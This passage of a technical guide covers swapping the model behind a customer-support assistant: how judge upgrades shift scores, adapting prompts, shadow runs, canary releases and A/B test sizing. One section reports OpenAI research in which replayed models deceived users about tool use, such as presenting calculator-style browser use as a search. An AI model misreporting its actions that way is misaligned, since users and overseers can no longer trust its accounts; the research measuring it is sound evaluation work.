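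Real shifts can be far larger. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had successive models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% on the accept side and Opus 5.5 rated 10%. No paper moved from reject to accept. The ranking of papers changed less, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two versions' rankings on another 57 papers.

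Telling both judges that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't close the gap. On a smaller sample, the gap was 68 points without that instruction and 79 points with it. The gap exists partly because the newer version raised more objections. When Guo had another model rewrite the critiques in a neutral form, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's listed 12. A team therefore can't count on recovering its old scores by asking the new judge to be more lenient.

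A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian practice exam essays marked out of 1,000, and the average mark changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points less than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite.

When models clearly differ in quality, a new judge will often rank them in the same order. In *WorldCast* (2026), a test of visual generation, three judges gave different absolute scores but ranked the models in largely the same order. Rankings of closely matched models are less stable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude Sonnet judges disagreed about the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs on one public benchmark. Successive releases are often closely matched, so the company can't assume that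 a new judge would have picked the same winner.

### What upgrades did to two fixed prompts

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept two judging prompts fixed and changed only the model, testing 23 versions from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families. Each judge read a search query and a passage of text, then graded the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. People had already graded the same pairs for the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC Deep Learning, a public evaluation of search systems.

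The first prompt, UMBRELA, takes the model through the criteria and asks for a grade. For the second, EXAM, a model first writes questions that a relevant passage should answer. The judge then rates from 0 to 5 how well the passage answers each one, and those ratings determine the grade. The researchers reused one set of questions within each line of models, so that only the grading could change.

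| Exact agreement with people | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA, 2019 data | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| EXAM, 2019 data | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| UMBRELA, 2020 data | 60.3% | 38.7% |
| EXAM, 2020 data | 50.4% | 51.4% |

The same upgrade made one prompt's results much worse and the other's slightly better. Exact agreement counts a grade of 2 as wrong even if people gave a 3. Under UMBRELA, the correlation between the judge's grades and people's barely changed on the 2020 data (0.55 to 0.54) and fell modestly on the 2019 data (0.61 to 0.56). GPT-5 mini may therefore have ordered the passages almost as well as its predecessor while using the scale differently.

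Yu and colleagues counted a regression whenever the older version's grade exactly matched the human grade and the newer version's didn't. Under UMBRELA, the regression rate from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini was 28.0%. They describe this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but their figures fit only if it is a share of all pairs. For example, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 the regression rate was 6.7% and the gain was 21.8%, and the difference matches the rise in overall agreement. On that reading, GPT-5 mini got wrong about half of the grades that GPT-4o mini had got right.

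Upgrades that raised average agreement with people also caused regressions. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed more often than version 3.1 did, but it misjudged 5.7% of the pairs that 3.1 had judged correctly. Minor updates caused the smallest changes, such as 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

The researchers suggest that a multi-step rubric makes small upgrades riskier, because one changed rating can change the final grade, but limits the damage from large upgrades by giving the model explicit rules to follow. The regression rates fit this explanation, though no experiment tested it directly. The upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash caused regressions of 4.8% under UMBRELA and 11.5% under EXAM, while the GPT mini upgrade caused 28.0% under UMBRELA and 11.5% under EXAM.

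The causes of regressions were studied only in the Gemini Flash line, where Gemini 3.8 Flash read the older and newer judges' reasoning and diagnosed nearly 12,000 cases. Under UMBRELA, the most common diagnosis (31%) was that the newer judge had given too much weight to one keyword or detail. Under EXAM, the most common (33%) was that the newer judge had graded slightly relevant passages as irrelevant, and in another 18% the grade contradicted the judge's own reasoning. These diagnoses come from one of the models under study, people checked only 50 of them, and they don't explain GPT-5 mini's poor result under UMBRELA.

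The study covers one task with four grades, and judging whether a passage is relevant differs from judging whether a support answer is right. A pass-or-fail judge would also not show a shift between two passing grades. The result is still a good reason for the support company to recheck its judging prompt whenever the model behind it changes.

### The changeover, step by step

The company should keep the application model, its prompt and the test suite unchanged while it does the following.

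1. Run the old and new judges on the same 800 stored answers, 400 from each application model, while the provider still serves the old judge. Run each judge twice.
2. Run the new judge on the calibration set, and calculate its sensitivity, specificity and J separately for the incumbent and the candidate.
3. Read the answers on which the two judges disagree. If they show a pattern, revise the judge's prompt and test it again on graded answers that played no part in the revision.
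4. If the new judge is good enough, rescore all the incumbent's stored answers with it, and compare every later candidate with those scores.

Running each judge twice shows how much of the disagreement is noise. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, and two runs of the same judge disagreed on between 0.13% and 9.7% of pairwise verdicts, depending on the judge and benchmark. The company should also count replies that its software can't read. In an early test, Ayyagari's software couldn't read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, so Ayyagari switched to an enforced output format. If the company's software records unreadable verdicts as failures, a new judge will look stricter when only its formatting has changed.

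Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three upgrades of open models on 348 research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each needing a different response.

| What changes | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores bunch together | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |
| The order of the answers | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
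| Mainly the level | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 | Adjust the scores or the threshold |

Mistral's written reasons were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading only a few could have missed the problem. The equivalent problem in a pass-or-fail judge is passing nearly everything. If almost all the changed verdicts went in the same direction, the new judge is probably stricter or more lenient than the old one. If many changed in each direction, the judges disagree about which answers are good.

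Zhang and Yang propose checking for these changes with about 200 calls on 48 proposals of varied quality, although they set the thresholds after seeing some of their data. When they applied the check to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it correctly showed that GPT-5.5 was stricter but understated the effect. The two judges' scores fell on opposite sides of the cutoff for 12.5% of the 48 proposals and 33% of a larger set. The support company should therefore use all its stored answers, which cost little to rescore.

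The second step needs no new grading, because the human grades don't depend on the judge. But with 100 graded answers per model, the judge's specificity is uncertain by about 23 points either way, so the check will reveal a judge that passes most bad answers, but not one that is slightly worse than the previous one.

Sunkavalli found that changing the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have made an unchanged group of students appear to lose 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 essays graded by people reduced the average false decline to almost nothing. But individual marks remained unreliable even after calibration, and the harshest inexpensive judge still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark. The company can therefore correct an average for a change of judge, but it can't treat a single changed verdict as evidence of a regression.

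If a judge scores on a scale, the team also has to reset the pass mark. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendations, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used a 1-to-10 scale differently under the same instructions. Guo found that two Opus versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers when each version's top 30% were kept, compared with 32 using the raw ratings. A fixed share suits a conference, but in a release test it would hide any overall change in quality. The team should instead set its pass mark from human grades.

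### Why not to change both models in one week

Suppose the company moves to the candidate and the new judge in the same week, and its judged pass rate falls from 85.25% to 81.0%. The candidate may be worse, the judge may be stricter, or both. The two scores can't show which, however many items are in the suite. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

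If the company saved the incumbent's answers, it can rescore them with the new judge and get 79.5%. The change of judge then accounts for a 5.75-point fall in the score, and the change of application model accounts for a 1.5-point rise. Even that rise is false, but the company could discover this only by having people grade both models' answers.

In live use, customers' questions change as well. Li (2026) proposes in *Who Drifted* that the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have graded. Changes to the application can't alter those answers, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

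The simplest order is to change the judge first, while the incumbent is still answering customers. If the provider is about to retire both the judge and the incumbent, the company should at least save the incumbent's answers and have the old judge score the candidate's before the shutdown.

### A pinned, self-hosted or current judge

A pinned judge is a dated snapshot that the team keeps using until the provider retires it. Counting from the dates in their names, GPT-4o mini will have lasted about 30 months and GPT-5 mini 16, long enough to compare several application releases with one judge. The model behind a pinned name can still change. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) checked the fingerprint that the provider returned with every judge call, but some providers don't return one.

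If the team downloads an open-weight judge and runs it on its own machines, nobody else can retire or alter it. Open-weight judges can also grade well. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human graders, and the most human-like included models of 30 to 72 billion parameters, which companies can host. In Yu and colleagues' study, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had the highest exact agreement of any judge under UMBRELA on the 2019 data, at 58.1%. But the team has to pay for hardware and maintenance, and a few thousand judgments per release would leave the machine idle most of the time.

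Freezing a judge doesn't keep it accurate, because the answers it grades keep changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics problems, every judge did worse on the newer answers, and retraining on newer answers helped. They studied only fine-tuned judges that chose between a right and a wrong answer, so a prompted judge's accuracy may change differently. The company can check its own judge by recalculating J whenever people grade a new finalist.

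There is only weak evidence that always using the provider's latest model gives the most accurate judge. Yang, Hou and Yang tested successive MiniMax releases on four sets of judgments and found no significant improvement from one release to the next. Yu and colleagues found no consistent improvement either. Each update also requires another changeover, and an alias can move to a new model halfway through a comparison. A current model is more useful for tasks that don't need comparable scores, such as explaining why an answer failed.

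For the support company, a pinned commercial judge is probably the best choice. It should come from a different family than the application models, since judges can favour models from their own family. The company can replace the judge when its J falls or its retirement date approaches, and should have tested a successor by then. Hosting a judge makes more sense for a company that scores answers all day, or that needs comparable scores for longer than a provider will keep a snapshot available.

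## Adapting prompts and surrounding software to the new model

The support company wrote its prompt to suit the incumbent. It added a line in capitals when the model didn't search the policy pages, and another when the answers ran too long. Running that prompt unchanged on the candidate may lead the company to underrate a better model. But if it spends two weeks rewriting the prompt for the candidate, it may overrate the candidate, because some of the rewrites will have raised the score by luck.

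To separate these effects, the company can score three setups on the same items in the same few days: the incumbent as customers get it now, the candidate with the old prompt, and the candidate with an adapted prompt. It adapts the prompt on a working set of, say, 150 items and runs the 400 held-out items only once the prompt is final.

| Setup | Working set (150 items) | Held-out items (400) |
|---|---|---|
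| Incumbent as it runs now | 85% | 340 passes (85%) |
| Candidate, old prompt | 83% | 332 passes (83%) |
| Candidate, adapted prompt | 90% | 348 passes (87%) |

If the candidate disagrees with the incumbent on 14% of items under each prompt, as before, the interval for the old prompt runs from −5.7 to +1.7 points and fails the 3-point margin. The interval for the adapted prompt runs from −1.7 to +5.7 points and passes. The adapted prompt scored 90% on the working set, which is 3 points too high because it was tuned on those items.

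The rewrite might also have helped the incumbent, for instance by clearing up an ambiguous rule about returns. Running the adapted prompt on the incumbent takes only 400 more answers. If the incumbent gains 4 points too, the company can get that improvement without switching.

Adapting the prompt for every candidate would take too long. Verint tested all its candidates with essentially the prompt it had written for Claude 3 Haiku, and tried new prompts only on the models it had not rejected. Some of the rejected models might have done better with their own prompts. A team can reduce the risk of rejecting a good model by first spending an hour on any recurring fault.

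### What usually needs changing

Providers publish migration advice with many releases. It is a good list of things to check, although the providers test on their own tasks.

A changed default reasoning setting is easy to miss because it causes no error, only differences in cost, speed and quality. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that doesn't set the effort level runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high on Fable 5.2. A line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Fable 5.1 from thinking first, but it doesn't work on Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Since thinking counts towards the limit on output length, a request with a tight limit can now end before the model has written any text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends that customers moving from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 test their current reasoning setting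 and then one level lower.

Output-format instructions may depend on a feature the new model lacks. Developers used to force a format by writing the first characters of Claude's answer, such as an opening bracket. Claude models from the 4.6 generation onwards reject such requests, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which recommends using output formats that the provider enforces instead. Examples in the prompt also reliably steer format and tone. But if the company copied its examples from the incumbent's answers, the new model may also imitate the length and habits of those answers.

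A newer model may also follow an instruction that the old one treated loosely. Anthropic warns in *Prompting Claude Opus 5* that a code reviewer told to report only serious problems may take this literally and report less. Telling Opus 5 to double-check its work makes it check too much, because it already checks unprompted. Developers wrote "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" for models that used their tools too rarely, but the same words can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use a tool too often.

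Length instructions may need opposite changes for different providers' models. Opus 5 writes longer answers than earlier Opus models, and lowering its effort setting doesn't reliably shorten them, so Anthropic recommends asking for brevity. GPT-5.6 writes shorter answers than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI warns that an old "Be concise" instruction can now make answers too brief.

Tool descriptions matter most for agents that can take actions. OpenAI recommends giving the model only the tools it needs, describing them briefly and precisely, and listing the actions that need approval in one place. Repeating "ask first" throughout a prompt can make GPT-5.6 request approval for harmless steps. For the support company, the refund tool's description should state that it moves money and that each order can be refunded only once.

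The support company's old prompt might contain this passage:

> CRITICAL: You MUST search the policy pages before every reply. Answer directly without deliberating. Be concise and only mention important exceptions. Double-check all dates before responding.

For the candidate, the company might try this:

> Search the policy pages when the customer asks about a rule, a deadline or a fee. Give the answer in the first sentence. Then state every condition that applies to this customer's order, with its deadline. Leave out background that the customer didn't ask for. If the pages don't settle the question, offer a human agent.

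Under the old prompt, the model must decide whether the 14-day limit is an important exception for the customer with the opened headphones. A model that strongly favors brevity might mention only the general 30-day period. The new prompt requires the model to state every condition that applies to her order. The company also removes the lines about deliberating and double-checking, and sets the effort level in the request.

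Changing all of this at once would make it hard to tell which edit helped. OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests.

### How much adapting the prompt gained

The best-documented repair comes from Tursio, whose search product turns business users' questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and had to replace that model before its shutdown in June 2025. Tursio first moved to a preview of GPT-4.5. OpenAI then gave three months' notice that it would shut the preview down, and Tursio later moved to GPT-4.1.

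| Model | Tests passed with the old prompts | Tests passed with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 100% | Not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.3% | Not reported |

Tursio's old prompts relied on GPT-4 to fill in what a question implied. When a user asked how something changed "over time", GPT-4.1 left out the instruction to sort by date. It also altered column names so they no longer matched the database. The GPT-4.5 preview added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software couldn't read.

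In simplified form, the old prompt for extracting search filters had three short sentences and some examples. The new one specified the exact output format, gave eight rules and showed three worked examples. One rule told the model to infer columns that the question didn't name, and another told it what to return when there were no filters. Prompts grew from a few lines to about a page.

Tripathi and colleagues revised the prompts until every test passed, so the 100% after the rewrite comes from the same tests that guided it. They report neither the number of tests nor any results on other questions. The old model's 100% has the same weakness, since Tursio had developed its prompts against those tests. The results show that a fairly small number of failures had identifiable causes that clearer instructions could fix. The first migration took a couple of months, and the company reports that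 its procedure now takes a couple of weeks. It has also built a set of 110 questions from production use for later migrations, the hardest of which leave a column, filter or sort order unstated.

Verint had less success. Casey and colleagues tried five new prompts on Nova 2 Lite and compared each with the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote two by hand from the provider's advice, one with key instructions in capitals and one that also asked for supporting evidence. Amazon's prompt-optimisation tool produced the third. They produced the other two by training MIPROv2, a program that searches for better instructions and examples, on part of HotpotQA. One aimed to satisfy Verint's judge and the other to match the words of the reference answers.

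| Prompt for Nova 2 Lite | Change in correctness, Verint's questions | Change in correctness, HotpotQA | Refusals, Verint's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | – | – | 2.1% |
| By hand, capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to +7.6) | +1.7 (−1.1 to +4.6) | 7.4% |
| By hand, with evidence | +2.0 (−2.3 to +6.5) | 0.0 (−2.7 to +2.6) | 6.4% |
| Amazon's tool | +2.5 (−1.6 to +7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) | 1.1% |
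| MIPROv2, word matching | +8.0 (+3.0 to +13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to +3.1) | 7.5% |
| MIPROv2, judge | +6.6 (+1.7 to +12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to +1.4) | 6.4% |

Casey and colleagues conclude that no variant was a significant improvement. That is true of the two test sets together, but on Verint's own questions the 90% intervals for both MIPROv2 prompts lie above zero. Those prompts also tripled the refusals on Verint's questions, and they did no better on HotpotQA, the kind of question they had been trained on. With five prompts and two test sets, one of the ten intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance alone. Verint was right not to trust the gains without more testing.

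*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an upgrade's benefit came from changed prompts. The researchers randomly assigned 1,893 people to an older image generator (DALL-E 2), a newer one (DALL-E 3), or the newer one with automatic prompt rewriting. Each person wrote at least ten prompts to reproduce a target picture. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3, a setup much like the second one in the support company's test.

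Running the old prompts on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the total gain. The remaining 48% came from the prompts that DALL-E 3's own users wrote, which were 24% longer and brought no significant benefit on DALL-E 2. The 48% estimate is imprecise, since its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval from less than 10% to about 90% of the total gain.

In a second experiment, 1,857 people designed logos from a short description. The new model alone accounted for 92.7% of the gain. Better prompts accounted for 7.2%, which was not significantly different from zero. A language model judged the logos, and people who rated a sample often disagreed with one another, so the logo scores were a much less clearly defined outcome than similarity to a target picture.

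Automatic prompt rewriting didn't substitute for users' own changes to their prompts. When GPT-4 expanded each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, without users' knowledge, people trying to reproduce a target picture lost 58% of the gain from the upgrade. The rewriting often added details that weren't in the target picture. It made no significant difference for logos.

These studies disagree partly because of the prompts they started with. Tursio's prompt left a lot unstated, and GPT-4.1 inferred less than GPT-4 had. Verint's prompt already limited the model to the supplied sources and fixed the output format, so the model probably had fewer gaps to fill. Participants in Jahani and colleagues' study had no earlier prompt.

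The measurements also differed in precision. Tursio lost only 2 points on GPT-4.1, while Verint's intervals extend about 3 to 5 points either side of the estimate, so Verint could easily have missed a repair as large as Tursio's. Both automatic methods that lowered performance, Amazon's on HotpotQA and GPT-4's on the target pictures, rewrote prompts without scoring the results against the task.

The support assistant resembles Tursio when code reads its output, such as refund amounts, and Verint when it answers from policy pages. The company should expect to fix a few specific faults and shouldn't count on a large gain.

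Tursio's longer prompts also may not suit current models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that old prompts often over-specify the process because earlier models needed more help. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's advice to begin with the smallest prompt that preserves what the product must do. In a sample of OpenAI's coding tests on GPT-5.6, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut cost by 33% to 67%. Anthropic, in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, reports removing over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, with no measurable loss on its tests. These figures come from coding agents with long prompts, so they don't show that a support company should cut most of its prompts, but they are a good reason to test a shorter version alongside a more explicit one.

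### The harness and fine-tuned models

Sometimes the prompt is fine and the code around it needs to change. Ben Kus of Box told Marshall that the harness probably affects results more than the choice among the strongest models, and that Box now tests the two together. Box writes in *The Half-Life of Our Agent Infrastructure Is Now Months* that model versions, the harness and the stores that agents search are layers that interact. Box gives no measurements in either account, but in the CORE-Bench case a less restrictive harness helped raise Claude Opus 4.5's score.

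A new model can also break the software around it. Fable 5.2 returns an error if the application changes its instructions, tool list or earlier messages during a conversation and then sends back the model's previous reasoning. A support assistant that inserts the latest order status into its instructions between messages could fail this way on the customer's second message. Tests that ask single questions would not catch this error, so the company needs some test conversations with several turns. Anthropic advises looking for such mid-conversation changes while still using the current model.

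Kim sorted 3,931 migrations in public code by the kind of code they contained. The results suggest how the work of migrating grows with the application's complexity.

| Application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tools | 5 | 63 |
| Search over documents | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Only 62 of the migrations involved fine-tuned models, and some of the added lines may have been unrelated work saved in the same commit. In the manually checked sample, migrating agents, document search or fine-tuned applications changed 8 or 9 files and added 224 to 411 lines. The difference between these applications and simple prompts is therefore better supported than the figure of 693.

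Fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new base model, so a team has to fine-tune again before it can compare the new model fairly with the old one. Before its shopping agent reached customers, PayPal fine-tuned a small, fast model to help them research and buy products. This improved accuracy, but not enough, according to Ren Zhang, who leads PayPal's AI products. PayPal later chose to fine-tune less, partly because the work needs a specialist team and has to be repeated for each new model.

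A company whose current model is fine-tuned should first test the new model with a good prompt and no fine-tuning. If the new model meets the margin this way, the company can avoid retraining now and at the next model retirement. Otherwise, it has to include training in the switching cost. It should keep its training examples in a form that any provider's model can use, and keep test items out of them.

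### When to stop adapting

The value of a better prompt gives little guidance on when to stop revising it. One point of pass rate is worth $24,000 a year to the support company. If an engineer costs $4,000 a week, a week's work pays for itself within a year if it raises the pass rate by a sixth of a point. That gain is far too small for the company's tests to detect, so the team would be guessing which edits to keep.

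The limit should come from what the working set can measure. If 7% of items change their result when the company reruns the same model, two versions of a prompt with five runs each on 150 items still differ by up to about 1.9 points through chance. Before it starts, the company could adopt a rule like this:

1. Read the failures and fix only faults that recur or that would be serious for a customer.
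2. Stop after two revisions in a row gain less than 2 points, or after two weeks, whichever comes first.
3. Run the held-out items once and apply the margin and the vetoes.

The two weeks have to fit within the $15,000 switching cost. Each additional week adds about 20 days to the time the company needs to recover that cost, even if the candidate matches the incumbent's quality.

If an optional candidate fails, the company keeps the incumbent. Similarly, Kus (2026) writes in *The Half Life of Agent Infrastructure* that Box reviews its technology regularly without committing to migrate each time. He also warns that repeated rebuilds wear down a team's trust and morale. When the incumbent is about to be retired, the company can't keep it, so it should adopt the best candidate and send the question types that still fail to human agents while it continues revising the prompt.

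## Trying the new model on live traffic

The support company's candidate, with its adapted prompt, met the 3-point margin on the held-out items. Those items can't show how customers will react to its answers, or how it will handle questions missing from the stored set. A team can find out in three ways, usually tried in this order.

| Method | Who sees the candidate's answers | What it can show | What it misses |
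|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Only the team | Errors, delays, cost, refusals and judged quality on current questions | Customers' reactions and most of a longer conversation |
| Limited release | A small share of customers | Serious failures in real use | Small differences in quality |
| Randomised A/B test | Often half of the customers | Differences in what customers do | Why they do it, and harm that appears later |

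### Shadow runs and replays

In a shadow run, the software sends a copy of each live request to the candidate model and stores its answer, while the customer sees only the current model's answer. A replay uses recent stored conversations instead. Fin, which sells a customer-support assistant, replays a few thousand past conversations through the current and candidate versions before it tests a change on customers. It may also try the change in a shadow run to check for errors and delays.

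In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well replaying conversations with a new model predicts its behaviour after release. They took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers, such as deceiving the user about tool use, then counted the same kinds in real conversations after the release.

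The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. A test built from deliberately difficult prompts was right in 7 of them. When little changed, the replay was no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

The replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the browser tool as a calculator and present the result as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most errors of this size to differences between the replay software and the live service. They could distinguish this cause from changes in users' questions because they had also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The support company can do a similar check by also running the incumbent in the shadow.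 If the incumbent refuses 2% of questions live and 6% in the shadow, the shadow setup is faulty and its results for the candidate mean little.

### Conversations and agents

A shadow run works well for the first answer in a conversation, but not for later ones. Suppose a customer wants to return headphones. The incumbent's reply is "What is your order number?", and she sends it. The candidate's reply, which she never sees, is "Have you opened the box?" On the next turn, the software gives the candidate the incumbent's question and the customer's answer, so from then on the team is measuring how well the candidate continues the incumbent's conversations. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, calls this static evaluation, as opposed to interactive evaluation, where the model's answer affects what comes next.

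When the candidate replies in a conversation that the incumbent began, the comparison can favour either model. The candidate's task is easier if the incumbent has already collected the right details, and harder if the incumbent has annoyed the customer in a way the candidate might have avoided.

One remedy is to have another language model play the customer, but the simulated customer may not behave like a real one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TurnFlow* that a simulator that improvised freely could drift from its scenario or reveal facts too early. They used fixed rules to choose what the simulated user does next, and used the language model only to interpret the answers and phrase the replies.

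Evidence is mixed on whether simulated turns improve predictions. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compared offline scores with live experiments on a conversational assistant at Meta. On 130 comparisons, adding three simulated turns raised a measure of agreement with the live results from 68.2% to 81.9%, but adding eight raised it only to 76.2%. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, adding three turns raised agreement by 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to +23.7, so the benefit is uncertain.

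Agents bring a further problem because their actions have real effects. If a shadow candidate can call the real refund tool, the customer may receive two refunds. The company can let the candidate look up orders but has to use a stand-in for every tool that changes something. After a simulated refund, the stand-in also has to report the order as refunded, or the candidate will see a contradiction.

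Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 sessions of a coding agent that OpenAI's employees had used. A second model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. With a basic simulator, the second model mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A support company would need much less, since its agent uses a few tools with predictable replies.

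### Releasing to a few customers

In a limited release, often called a canary, a small share of customers gets the new model and the rest stay on the current one. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a canary in which the new model takes about 10% of traffic and the software automatically returns that traffic to the current model if the new model's measurements get worse.

The team has to write down the triggers for that return before the release starts. For the support company, these could be more failed requests, slow replies, answers in the wrong format, and a doubling of escalations (questions passed to a human agent). With 10% of traffic, the candidate answers about 330 questions a day, so the company would probably notice within a day or so if escalations doubled from 5% to 10%.

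A limited release can also catch rare failures that justify a veto. If the candidate revealed another customer's order once in 1,000 answers, there would be a 95% chance of at least one such case in 3,000 answers. Collecting that many would take nine days at a 10% share of traffic. The company would notice these cases only if it checked for them, for example with code that searches each answer for other customers' order numbers.

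Small declines take much longer to detect than large ones. Comparisons can also mislead if the company chooses which customers get the new model. Staff or volunteers may be more patient than ordinary customers, which would make the new model look better than it is.

### How many customers an A/B test needs

In an A/B test, the software assigns customers to the two models at random. This makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference in their results comes from the model or from chance. Escalation is a natural main measure for the support company.

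Suppose a conversation with a human agent costs $6 and one wrong answer in three leads to such a conversation. This matches the earlier estimate that a wrong answer costs $2 on average. A 3-point loss of pass rate, the company's limit, would then appear as a 1-point rise in escalations. The test therefore has to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 6%. A common rule of thumb for a test at the 5% threshold with an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

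answers per group = 16 × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ difference²

With a rate of 0.05 and a difference of 0.01, this gives 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0001 = 7,600 answers in each group. The company answers about 3,300 questions a day, so an even split takes about five days. A more exact formula, which allows for the larger variation at 6%, gives about 8,200 answers per group, which still takes about five days.

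Smaller shares take longer but expose fewer customers.

| Share on the candidate | Total questions needed | Time | Answers from the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15,200 | 5 days | 7,600 |
| 10% | 42,200 | 13 days | 4,200 |
| 5% | 80,000 | 24 days | 4,000 |
| 1% | 384,000 | 115 days | 3,800 |

Sending 1% of traffic to the candidate instead of half cuts the number of customers who use it during the test by half, but makes the test take 25 times as long. A company could reasonably send it 1% or 10% for a few days to look for serious failures, then switch to an even split to measure the difference between the models.

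The test should run for a whole week, even if five days would provide enough questions, because, as Fin points out, Monday's traffic differs from Saturday's. The company should also assign each customer, rather than each question, to a model so that nobody switches models in the middle of a problem. If customers ask two questions on average and the outcomes for one customer have a correlation of 0.2, a week's 11,700 questions per group provide as much information as about 9,700 independent ones, still more than the 8,200 needed.

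Under the assumptions above, a live test with 15,200 questions can detect a 3-point loss of pass rate, about the same loss that 1,200 stored items can detect. Stored items are more sensitive because both models answer the same questions, so their results can be paired. In a live test, the two groups ask different questions. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) shows that, for this reason, A/B tests can pick the worse of two algorithms more often than offline evaluation does. A live test is still worth running because it measures what customers do rather than how a judge rates the answers.

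### Checking the results early

Stopping a test as soon as the difference looks significant makes a false alarm more likely, and a team that watches the results every day will be tempted to do it. Even when the two models are equally good, the measured difference drifts above and below zero as answers come in, so each check is another chance to mistake a random swing for a real difference. One check at the end gives a false alarm 5% of the time, five evenly spaced checks give at least one 14% of the time, and ten give at least one 19% of the time.

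A sequential test allows early checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. The team fixes the number of checks in advance and chooses a set of thresholds that keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. These are two standard sets of thresholds for five checks.

| Check | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien-Fleming: stop if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
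| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's thresholds make early stops easier but require up to 23% more answers for the same chance of detecting a difference. The O'Brien-Fleming thresholds require only about 3% more and suit the support company better. They are strict at first, but in a week-long test with an even split, a candidate that doubled escalations would almost certainly cross even the first threshold.

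The company should stop the test early only if the candidate is causing harm. Even if the candidate looks better on Wednesday, weekend customers may respond differently. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the difference, because the team probably stops when luck has added to it. The canary's limits on errors and delays stay in force throughout, since they catch broken software and don't need a statistical test.

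### What customers' behaviour measures

People can't grade 15,000 live answers, so teams rely on what customers and staff do next. That behavior can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers.

| Signal | What it usually suggests | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation to staff | The assistant couldn't help | A candidate that correctly hands over hard cases escalates more |
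| Retries and rewording | The first answer missed the point | Customers who give up don't retry |
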